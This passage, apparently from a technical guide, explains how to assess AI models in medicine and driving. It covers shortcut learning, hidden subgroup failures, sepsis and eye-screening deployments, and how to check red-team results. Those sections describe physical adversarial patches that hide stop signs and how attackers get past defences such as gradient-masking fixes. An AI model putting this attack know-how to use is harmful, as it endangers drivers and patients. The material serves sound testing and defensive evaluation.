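When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the shortcut was useless and the model did as well in Indiana as on the original sources. As the rates moved apart, the score on the original sources rose, but the score in Indiana did not. It may have fallen, but the Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia images, too few to be sure. A buyer shown a high score from several hospitals combined should ask for the score within each one.

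The AUROC also doesn't show how to choose the score at which the model raises an alarm, which every clinic must do. Zech and colleagues set this threshold separately for each test so that the model caught at least 95% of the pneumonia cases. In Indiana, it then flagged 77% of the patients without pneumonia. Setting the threshold this way also requires labelled images from the new hospital.

Some of the differences between sites may come from how the images were labelled. At Mount Sinai, the labelling software counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while people labelled the Indiana images from the written reports. A tester can check for this by having the same radiologists label a sample from every site.

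### Different scanners, different years

A model can learn a similar shortcut inside one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. They later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the scanner would help a model guess the diagnosis.

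The researchers noticed the inverted colours only when they looked through the images. A tester who suspects such a shortcut can convert all the images to one colour scheme and score the model again. If the score changes, the model was probably using the colour scheme.

Performance can also differ between two sets of images from the same institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on X-rays from a single institution. It had an AUROC of 0.76 on patients from the period that supplied its training data, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on a second set that ran until January 2022. One successful test at the buyer's own hospital therefore doesn't settle the matter for later years. (A later section covers what regulators require manufacturers to monitor after sale.)

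### Finding and hiding a shortcut

A fall in performance suggests that a model uses a shortcut but doesn't show which one. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, looked for the shortcuts used by models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Like the developers of several published models, they took COVID-19 images from one source and images of other patients from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

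DeGrave and colleagues trained models on two such datasets and tested each model on the other dataset. One dataset combined COVID-19 images from publications and websites with older NIH X-rays. The other came entirely from the region of Valencia in Spain, which the team expected to reduce the problem, but it did not. They report that the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other, so the models lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first test and more than half in the second.

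Simpler networks lost as much performance. The gap also remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so mild cases with clear lungs did not explain the gap.

To find the shortcuts, the team computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a model's output. Let f be the output, x the X-ray in question and x′ an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19. The method blends x′ gradually into x and records how sensitive f is to each pixel along the way:

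importance of pixel i = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, measured at the blended image x′ + α(x − x′),

where α runs from 0 to 1. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted left and right markers, arrows and the edges of the picture. The researchers then trained generative adversarial networks to make healthy X-rays look like COVID-19 cases and the reverse. These networks changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but they often added or removed markers too.

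Both methods suggest what a model may be using, and editing an image can test this. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a COVID-19 X-ray and a healthy one. With the marker from the COVID-19 image, the healthy patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Because pasting anything into an X-ray might disturb a model, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the probability more than the marker did.

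The reverse swap lowered the sick patient's predicted probability of COVID-19 more than any random patch did, but only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model would still have diagnosed the disease. A tester should therefore report how often hiding a shortcut changes the diagnosis, as well as whether it changes the score.

The researchers also explain why testing a model at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, even at hospitals they were not trained on. Suppose that 60% of COVID-19 patients and 40% of other patients are men at both the old hospital and the new one. A model that recognised only sex would have an AUROC of 0.6 at both, so the test would show no drop in performance. Editing images can expose a shortcut that works at both hospitals, but only if the tester thinks of that shortcut.

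Developers can look for shortcuts in a dataset before they train a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that can use only one property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images in a dataset from the others, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but neither in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. Those three could still contain other shortcuts, such as markers.

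In an interview with Physics World, Janizek said that better data had improved the models far more than new network designs. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply images from patients with and without the disease, which would have prevented the worst of the confusion between hospital and diagnosis.

### Whether resistance to noise carries over

A buyer shouldn't accept a manufacturer's results against adversarial noise as evidence that a model will work in a new hospital. Noise tests usually limit the change to each pixel to a few steps out of 255, while a metal token or an inverted colour scheme can change a pixel by almost the whole range. A model could give the same answer under every permitted noise pattern and still base that answer on the token. Conversely, a model that uses only lung tissue might work in every hospital but fail when an attacker computes noise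 against it.

Zech and colleagues suggest that networks can pick up subtle traces of image processing or compression. If those traces are smaller than the noise used in adversarial training, the training should make them harder for a model to exploit. But it might also push the model towards larger shortcuts, such as markers.

Neither Zech and colleagues nor DeGrave and colleagues attacked their models with noise, so their results can't show whether the models that resisted noise better also lost less performance at a new hospital. Two studies from earlier sections offer only indirect evidence, because neither involved a new hospital. Chest X-ray models that withstood noise did much worse on images that Rafferty and colleagues generated, and the pathology network that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues hardened against noise still failed under another type of attack.

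To test directly whether models that withstand noise also perform well at new hospitals, researchers would have to measure how much performance each of many models loses under noise and at several new hospitals, then compare the two losses across models. Without such results for the type of model on offer, a buyer needs both the noise test and the test at new hospitals.

### Subgroups that an average hides

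Suppose a model finds 90% of the cancers in a test, and one subtype makes up a tenth of them. The model may be finding only 40% of that subtype, as long as it finds 95.6% of the rest:

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 95.6% = 90%.

At a hospital where the subtype makes up 30% of cancers, the same model would find only 79% of all cancers, even if the scanner and software were unchanged.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared three ways of finding such subgroups. One is to list the important subtypes in advance and label every test case, which a radiologist did for 643 hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of them overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the cases and roughly a third of the misses. With only 38 subtle cases, the 90% figure could easily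 be several points too high or too low.

The method finds only the subtypes that somebody thought to list. The alternative is to look for patterns in the model's mistakes. A radiologist who did this with a model for detecting a collapsed lung noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the model had apparently learned to recognise patients who had already been treated. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Untreated cases are the dangerous ones, but 80% of the cases in the test had a drain.

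The third method uses software to group images that the network represents in similar ways, then compares the groups' error rates. In the collapsed-lung data, 84% of the cases in a group with few errors had a drain, compared with 17% in a group with many errors. The software wasn't given information about drains, so a person would still have had to spot the difference by looking at the images. On bone X-rays, the method failed to separate the subgroups that the researchers already knew about.

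Testers often split results by age, sex or another recorded attribute. This is necessary for checking fairness but can't reveal a problem linked to an attribute that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the subgroups that matter in a clinic don't always match the information developers have. Testers can instead group images by the network's own features, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) objects that training tends to remove irrelevant differences between images from those features, which may then no longer contain the scanner difference that causes the errors. The features can retain such differences, though, as in the pneumonia study, where they varied more with the hospital than with the disease.

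A test set must be large to measure performance precisely in a small subgroup. If it contains 200 cancers, a subtype that makes up a tenth of them has only 20 cases. Finding 8 of those 20 gives a sensitivity of 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 19% to 64%. A buyer who cares about a rare subtype, or about the kind of unusual anatomy that led the vision-language models in the previous section to make errors, should have extra such cases added to the test and their results reported separately.

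### A sepsis alarm in use at hundreds of hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that uses patient records to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random hospitalisation with sepsis higher than a random one without, was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. MedCity News (2021) misread this figure as the share of patients the model classified correctly.

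Epic replied that a higher threshold would have suited doctors and nurses and reduced false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and changing it doesn't affect the AUROC. The definition of sepsis better explains part of the gap. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which his team considered too imprecise.

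The model also used antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the order is a clue rather like the chest drain. The model can score well by recognising patients whom doctors have already identified, which makes its warning less useful.

Results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests with AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Conditions also changed over time. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan switched off the alerts because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that the new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, but that even accurate alerts can overwhelm staff when many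 patients are seriously ill.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after the new version went live. The old version kept running in the background on the same patients, allowing a fair comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site.

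| Health system | AUROC, new version | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Michigan would have to set its alarm threshold at a score of 14 to catch the same share of cases that Emory catches at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss far more patients than it expected.

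The last column gives the share of sepsis cases that the study left out because the patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against using the scores of such patients. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. An early warning could hardly have helped patients who were already that ill on arrival, but a hospital should know that the 60% figure excludes them.

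Alerts can also influence the result they are meant to predict. The study counted a patient as infected only if staff had ordered antibiotics and a culture, and an alert may prompt both. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the new version went live, which makes a large distortion less likely. They did not study whether the model saved lives. The model also uses patient records, so the results are weak evidence about how imaging products perform at new hospitals.

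### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A model that reads images well can still be hard to use in a busy clinic. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand that used Google's software to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. They found that conditions in the clinics affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. The software already had a European CE mark that covered its use in Thailand, but this clearance had not established how well it would work there. *From Proof of Concept to Production*, a letter about the study, concluded that the technology wasn't yet working well in practice.

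A test on clean, stored photographs leaves out two common problems, poor images and slow internet connections. Suppose a model detects 95% of diseased eyes but returns a result for only 80% of patients, because the other photographs are too dark or fail to upload. If nobody follows up the patients without results, the clinic finds 76% of the disease. A tester should count everyone who comes in for screening, including those who leave without a result, and use the clinic's own camera, lighting and connection.

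A later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, did count unreadable images. It covered 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The software was 94.7% accurate in detecting sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for further care because of eye disease, poor vision or an image that the software could not grade. Referring people with unreadable images keeps them from being missed, but each referral takes up an appointment. Retina specialists also checked every image as a precaution, so the study can't show what would happen in a clinic that relied on the software alone.

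## Checking whether a red-team result holds outside the test

A red-team result from a car park, a simulator or a set of stored scans is useful to a buyer only if it also holds on the road or in the clinic. An assessor can judge this by checking, in order, the controls, the number of runs, the simulator, the retest after any fix, and how plausible the attacker is. The early checks take little work, and a result that fails them doesn't justify the more demanding later ones.

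### Controls

If a detector already misses a plain stop sign from 25 metres away, missing a patched one from there is no evidence that the patch works. The tester therefore has to run the unaltered input at the same distances and angles and in the same light. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, call the difference the attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it.

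The best-scoring sign attack in the first section had a success rate of 71%, but its attack gain was only about 5 percentage points.

Comparing a altered sign with an unaltered one can't show whether the pattern itself matters, because any sticker hides part of the sign. The tester also needs to try a random pattern of the same size in the same place. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) includes this control in tests of patches that hide people from detectors. The researchers designed their patterns on YOLOv2 and tried them on other detectors. The scores below are average precision, which falls when a detector misses people or reports people who aren't there. Every detector scores 100 on unaltered pictures because the researchers used its own results on those pictures as the correct answers.

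| Detector | Score, random pattern | Score, best optimised pattern | Share of the drop that a random pattern also causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92.2 | 16.3 | 9% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.5 | 68.9 | 18% |
| DETR | 77.7 | 48.9 | 44% |
| YOLOv5x | 88.4 | 77.8 | 52% |

On YOLOv2, the optimisation clearly caused most of the drop in performance. On YOLOv5x, a random pattern caused about half as large a drop as the best optimised one, so a tester who hadn't tried a random pattern as a control would have attributed the whole drop to the optimisation.

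For the physical tests, the researchers put a screen on life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and showed every pattern in the same position, along with random noise and a plain black screen. They also tried the patterns physically on detectors other than YOLOv2, but left out those results because they were "not good enough to be reported". An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every test the team ran, including failed ones.

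Wang and colleagues tested production cars with 14 signs, two plain and 12 with attack patterns. None of the signs had a random pattern. Two of the attack patterns hid the stop sign from one car, but covering part of the sign may have been enough. Four other patterns failed to hide the sign from the same car, which makes that explanation less likely, though they may have covered different parts of the sign.

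Red-team tests of medical AI also need both controls. For a language model, the equivalent of a random pattern is a harmless sentence of the same length as the attacker's.

### How many runs

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs. The probability that it fails n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of p at which this probability is exactly 5%:

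upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the formula for fatality-free miles from an earlier section, solved for the rate instead of the distance.

| Runs, none successful | The true success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three failures in a row are weak evidence that an attack doesn't work, because an attack that works half the time will fail all three runs in one test out of eight. Similarly, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

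Wang and colleagues ran each combination of car, sign and attack three times and got the same result all three times. They argue that they couldn't calculate statistical significance for a single combination because identical results have no variance. They also argue that a few more runs would probably have changed nothing, because a car gets several chances to detect the sign on each approach. They may be right about the extra runs, but the bound above doesn't require any variance, and it allows a wide range of possible success rates for each of the 28 failed combinations.

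Time limited the number of runs. Driving past 14 signs three times each took over two hours per car, and the team estimated that 30 runs per sign would take at least 10 hours, during which the sunlight would change completely. A tester with only two hours could instead make all 42 drives past one patterned sign, and if the attack never succeeded, the bound would fall to 6.9%. Earlier researchers who attacked production cars had tried each attack only once.

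Pooling runs on different cars gives a larger sample but can hide differences between the cars. In the production-car tests, 6 of 90 attack runs succeeded. If all 90 shared one success rate, its 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 14%. But the success rate clearly differed between cars. Six of the 18 runs against one car's stop-sign reading succeeded, while the other 72 runs all failed. The pooled figure therefore greatly understates how vulnerable that car's stop-sign reading was.

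Pooling also exaggerates how much the tester knows about other cars. If a pattern fools a car once, it will probably do so again, so a second run on that car reveals little about a different model. The sample for estimating how many car models are vulnerable is therefore four, one of which failed. Even if the team had picked the four at random, that result would be compatible with anywhere from about 1% to 81% of all models being vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' significance test covers all 30 combinations together, but it can't narrow this range because both successful attacks were on the same car.

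The same problem is worse with video frames. A thousand frames from one drive show the same sign in the same light, so they provide closer to one run's worth of evidence than a thousand. A tester can safely pool runs that share the car, software version, pattern and conditions. Other runs should be reported separately or analyzed with a statistical model that estimates how much cars differ.

The tester should also set the number of runs beforehand, because anyone who keeps going until an attack works will eventually have a success to report.

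### Comparing the simulator with the track

Simulation makes thousands of test runs practical, but the results may differ from those of a real car on the road. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) distinguishes two ways in which this can mislead testers. A simulator that is easier to drive in than the real world misses real failures and gives false confidence. One that is harder, or wrong in some detail, raises false alarms, and engineers waste time on faults that don't exist.

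Of 235 reviewed studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 132 compared the two directly or under matched conditions. Only 34 reported safety outcomes such as collisions, and only 61 combined different types of measurement, such as what the sensors detected and how the vehicle moved. Comparing images alone can show that a simulated street looks right, but not that a car would brake in time.

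In a paired comparison, the tester sets up the same road, obstacles and starting position in the simulator and on a track, and runs the same driving software several times in each. Real runs also differ from each other, so the tester needs to know how much they vary before attributing a difference to simulator error. The track tests must include some scenarios that the simulated car passed, because repeating only the simulated crashes can reveal false alarms but not failures that the simulator missed.

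Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, made such a comparison with a small-scale car on indoor tracks. They tested two driving programs, an end-to-end network that steers by camera and a modular program that detects obstacles with a depth sensor. They used full simulation, fully real runs, and two mixtures. In one mixture, a real car drove on the track but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software added virtual objects to the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the road.

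| Program and course | Real | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles near a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

On the same course, the simulator made one program look worse than it was and the other look better. In a new room, the error for the end-to-end program reversed. No single correction factor could correct these errors, so a developer can't validate a simulator once and then trust it for every program and place.

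To trace the modular program's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The program then completed all eight runs both in reality and in simulation, so its real-world failures came from errors in detecting obstacles, which the simulator had made too easy. The end-to-end program failed with simulated images even when the car was real, which also suggests a problem with the images.

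These samples are small. If the modular program had the same failure rate in reality and in simulation, all four failures would occur in the real runs about 4% of the time. The team also repeated the real runs until at least four had succeeded, so the result of 4 in 8 partly reflects when the team stopped. Tests on a small indoor car also can't show how large the errors would be for a full-size car on a road.

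A simulator can produce the right number of failures for the wrong reason. With simulated sensors, for example, the modular program hit a different obstacle from the one it hit in reality. The researchers therefore also compared the cars' paths, using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks one path and a dog walks the other, each at any speed but never backwards, this distance is the length of the shortest lead that would let both finish. When the end-to-end program drove the course with obstacles near a bend, on a track 4 metres wide, its simulated path differed from the real one by 3.25 metres and its mixed-reality path by 0.30 metres.

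Each of the car's movements needs to be checked separately. The car braked in 16 centimetres in simulation and 18 in reality, and its simulated right turns were 14% tighter than the real ones. Left turns were 45% tighter, probably because the real car steered unevenly and the developers had adjusted the simulator to match its right turns. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), the simulated and real vehicles rotated in the same way, but the simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration and only about a tenth of the real peak roll. A tester using that simulator could be warned of a skid that wouldn't really happen and, in the same run, miss a real risk of rollover.

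Averages can hide errors in simulated patches too. Yuan and Zhang photographed seven objects, including three road signs, and built three-dimensional computer models of the scenes. They stuck a printed patch on each real object, photographed it from many positions and generated a matching picture from each position. They also tried the common shortcut of tilting and scaling a flat image of the patch and pasting it onto the picture. The table shows how often the patch made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label.

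| Camera position | Real photographs | Flat overlay | Modelled scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |
| Under 1 metre, at a steep angle | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0% |
| 3 metres or more, nearly head-on | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |

Across all positions, results from the modelled scene were within a percentage point of the real ones, which the researchers describe as 99.3% consistency. At 3 metres or more, the difference was about 17 points. The researchers attribute this to the object's small size in the picture and restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances, but a car has to read a sign from much further away. They also placed virtual patches in 28 real street scenes and tested object detectors on them, though they had checked the method only on a classifier and on other scenes. The street results are therefore a reasonable guide to which viewing angles favour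 an attacker, but not to how often a patch would work on the road.

Which quantities must agree depends on the claim. If the claim is that a patch hides a sign, the detection rates have to match at each distance. If it is that the car leaves its lane, the steering and the path have to match, and for a crash, so do the braking distance, the impact speed and the place where things went wrong. The same applies to claims that a safeguard works. In the CARLA tests by Wong and colleagues, a GPS rule kept misled cars in their lanes, but a developer who wants to rely on such a rule must first compare the simulated GPS errors with real ones. The assessor should ask what size of disagreement the tester had decided to accept before seeing the results. (The next section covers what regulators require of simulators.)

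Medical testing has a similar gap when testers alter stored images instead of working in a clinic. A paired test would photograph the same patients with the hospital's own camera, run the images through its network and software, and compare the results with those from the stored files.

### Retesting after a fix

A manufacturer that learns of an attack will usually change its software and show that the attack no longer works. An attacker who learns of the change will look for a way around it, so the manufacturer also has to test the fix against an attack designed to defeat it.

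A fix can disable the tester's method without removing the weakness. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model receives the image. Making a pixel very slightly lighter then almost always leaves the model's input unchanged, so the gradient is zero and the standard white-box attack can't use it to choose which changes to make. The attack's success rate falls sharply, but images that fool the model still exist, and rounding may make some changes larger. A pixel at 110 rounds to 96 and a pixel at 114 rounds to 128, so a permitted change of 4 becomes a change of 32.

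The attacker can ignore the rounding step when calculating the gradient, then try the resulting input on the complete system. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this weakness "obfuscated gradients" and got past most of the defences they examined.

An assessor can look for two warning signs. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if black-box attacks succeed more often, the white-box test isn't working properly. The success rate should also approach 100% as the permitted change to each pixel grows, because an attacker who can change every pixel by any amount can replace the whole image. If the rate levels off well below that, the tester probably needs a better attack.

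A retest also has to measure what the fix does to ordinary inputs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences on digital images and on 540 photographs of a printed patch. One defence, PAD, did well on the digital images, but many others did better on the photographs. PAD found and removed the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches, which led the detector to make wrong predictions. An attacker who knew this might not need to evade PAD, because clothing that it mistakes for a patch could make it remove the wearer from the image. A retest with the original patch would probably not reveal this weakness.

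A retest must use the same conditions as the first test. In the same experiments, without any defence, the detector's score rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres from the patch, and the patch became less effective in brighter light. A manufacturer that retested from further away or in brighter light would appear to have improved its system without changing it.

The result of a retest also depends on whether the attacker is trying to hide a sign or make the car see a false one. Wang and colleagues point out that if a car remembers the signs it detects, a defence needs to work only once during the approach to stop a hiding attack, but every time to stop a false sign. In the earlier example of a car with 10 independent chances to detect a sign, a defence that cuts a patch's chance of hiding the sign each time from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the attack's overall success from 35% to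 3%. A defence that halves a false sign's chance of working each time, from 0.1 to 0.05, reduces overall success only from 65% to 40%. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise the 3% while its cars remained vulnerable to false signs.

The effort behind two attacks is harder to compare than the test conditions. If a red team spent three weeks on the first attack and one afternoon on the retest, a lower success rate may only reflect the shorter search. The team running the retest should have a full description of the fix and at least as much time as was spent on the first attack.

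### Would anyone carry out the attack?

An attack can pass all these checks and still be one that nobody would bother to carry out. Security assessors treat risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Hamon and Junklewitz of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre looked at likelihood from the attacker's side. They tried to reproduce GRAPHITE, a published method for designing patches that make a classifier misread traffic signs.

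The published description of the attack left out important settings, and the code needed repairs. The researchers who repeated the work wrote their own version, which had a success rate of 75% on simulated views of the signs, close to the original 78%. On a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 55%. In another test, the rate was 70% with mild blur and noise, 23% with a change of perspective, and 7% when the change of perspective was combined with a slight rotation, a shift in colour, and stronger brightness and saturation. The researchers also printed patches on office paper and stuck them to a real stop sign in a laboratory, where a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked.

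They concluded that such attacks aren't easy to carry out on real roads without substantial resources and knowledge. This is good evidence of the effort this method required in 2023 from a team with limited time, but weaker evidence about a determined attacker, who could design the patch to withstand the disturbances that defeated it. Much of the effort was programming, which working code or a coding assistant can reduce. The two printed patterns that later fooled a production car came from older methods that Wang and colleagues had rebuilt.

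An attack's cost matters little if the attacker can't reach the target. Anyone can walk up to a stop sign, but someone who wants to alter a mammogram has to get into the hospital's network or already work there. Nguyen and colleagues assumed an attacker who had already broken into the car's software, knew its neural network and could intercept messages between its parts. This attacker could alter camera images or overwrite the steering commands, and overwriting the commands had a larger effect in their tests. Altering the images makes sense only for someone who wants the failure to look like an ordinary mistake. A manufacturer facing this attacker would do better to keep intruders out of the software than to harden the neural network against noise.

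Many of the attacks on signs have easier alternatives. Hamon and Junklewitz note that randomly altering a sign might work about as well as a calculated patch, and a vandal can just remove the sign. A missing sign endangers human drivers too, so the calculated patch has an advantage only if the attacker wants to affect machines without people noticing. The comparison would also change if someone could remotely alter the images inside a whole fleet, because one attack would then affect thousands of cars.

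Motive is the hardest of these to judge. Hamon and Junklewitz found no empirical support for assumptions about why anyone would attack traffic signs this way or what they would gain. In medicine, fraud is a clearer motive, although a fraudster may earn just as much by swapping images or choosing a misleading billing code.

An assessor can give an attack lower priority if no one is likely to attempt it, but should first ask whether the same failure could happen by accident. The repeating stripes that confuse stereo cameras also occur on fences, and a wrong caption on a scan can come from a filing mistake. In those cases, the manufacturer has a safety problem even without an attacker.

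### Why few recorded attacks prove little

Buyers often ask whether anyone has carried out such an attack outside a test. Security researchers made Teslas follow false lane lines and misread a speed limit, but these were demonstrations.

The small number of real attacks on record is reassuring only if attacks are usually detected. An attack is recorded only if someone notices the failure, suspects a deliberate cause, finds evidence and publishes it. A driver whose car misses a stop sign will probably brake and blame the software. Three of the four production cars show a speed limit only after passing the sign, so a driver who sees nothing on the dashboard may not realise that the car missed one. The patch may look like graffiti, and the attacker can remove it afterwards. A hospital may have nothing to compare an altered scan with unless someone kept the original file.

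Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Wang and colleagues told the manufacturers about their results and, under an agreement with them, did not name the cars they had tested. That was responsible disclosure, but owners of the vulnerable car can't tell from the paper that it is theirs.

The formula for unsuccessful runs shows how much these gaps matter. Let d be the probability that an attack ends up in the public record. If N attacks have happened independently, the probability that none is on record is (1 − d)ᴺ. If d is 50%, an empty record would rule out more than about four attacks at 95% confidence. If d is 1%, an empty record would be compatible with nearly 300. Nobody has a good estimate of d for attacks on driving or diagnostic models, so the record can't support a claim that attacks are rare or that many have gone unnoticed.

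People are more likely to find attacks if they look for them. Researchers found the 100 adversarial phishing pages described in the first section by reviewing cases where a detector was uncertain. Carmakers could similarly review stored camera frames from places where their cars repeatedly miss a sign, and hospitals could compare scans with digitally signed originals whenever a model and a later biopsy disagree.

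## What vehicle regulators accept as evidence

A manufacturer's duty to act on a red-team result depends on where it sells the car. In the EU, Japan, the UK and other countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission, called type approval, before it may sell a new type of vehicle. Before granting it, the authority or a testing company working for it reads the manufacturer's documents and runs or watches tests.

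In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal agency approves the vehicles before sale. None of these standards covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and order a recall, so test evidence matters mostly after sale, when the agency demands it or an outsider sends it in.

### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation No. 155

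UN Regulation No. 155 comes closest to covering deliberate attacks, and the EU has applied it to all new cars since July 2024. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, the company-wide process for finding risks, testing protections and responding to new attacks. The certificate lasts up to three years, and the manufacturer must report on its monitoring at least once a year.

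The manufacturer must then assess the risks for each vehicle type, deal with them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its protections before approval. The authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks the manufacturer rated high. The regulation sets no minimum number of test runs and no maximum success rate for an attack.

An annex lists 32 threats, including attacks on the manufacturer's servers, wireless links and software updates. It doesn't name adversarial examples. The closest entry, on physical manipulation, includes altering the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet to tamper with a sensor on the gearbox.

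Lawyers could argue either way about whether this entry covers a stop sign with a printed pattern on it. The pattern alters what the camera collects, and the manufacturer must consider relevant risks beyond those listed. But the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and the pattern never touches one. The annex's countermeasure for this threat is to prevent unauthorised access, which can't protect a sign on a public street.

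A laser attack on a lidar fits the annex's list better. The list includes false messages sent to the vehicle, such as fake satellite-positioning signals, and the annex calls for the vehicle to check that messages are authentic. A lidar can partly do this by marking its own pulses, but a camera cannot authenticate a stop sign.

Even if an authority decided that the regulation covers patterned signs, the manufacturer would be the first to estimate the risk. It could rate the risk as low, citing Hamon and Junklewitz's conclusion that such attacks take substantial resources and knowledge. The authority would then be less likely to include that risk in the sample.

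### Driverless vehicles in the EU

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers level 3 systems on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, but a later amendment allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and tests the car on a track and on public roads. Approval is not evidence that a car can recognize stop signs, because the roads covered don't normally have them.

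The EU has its own law for vehicles that need no driver, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that operate in a fixed area, on a fixed route or in a car park. An amendment took effect on 24 March 2026 and lifted the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The amendment also adapts several definitions to the UN's rules, according to the recitals on Europalov, a Norwegian website about EU law. The requirements below come from the 2022 text.

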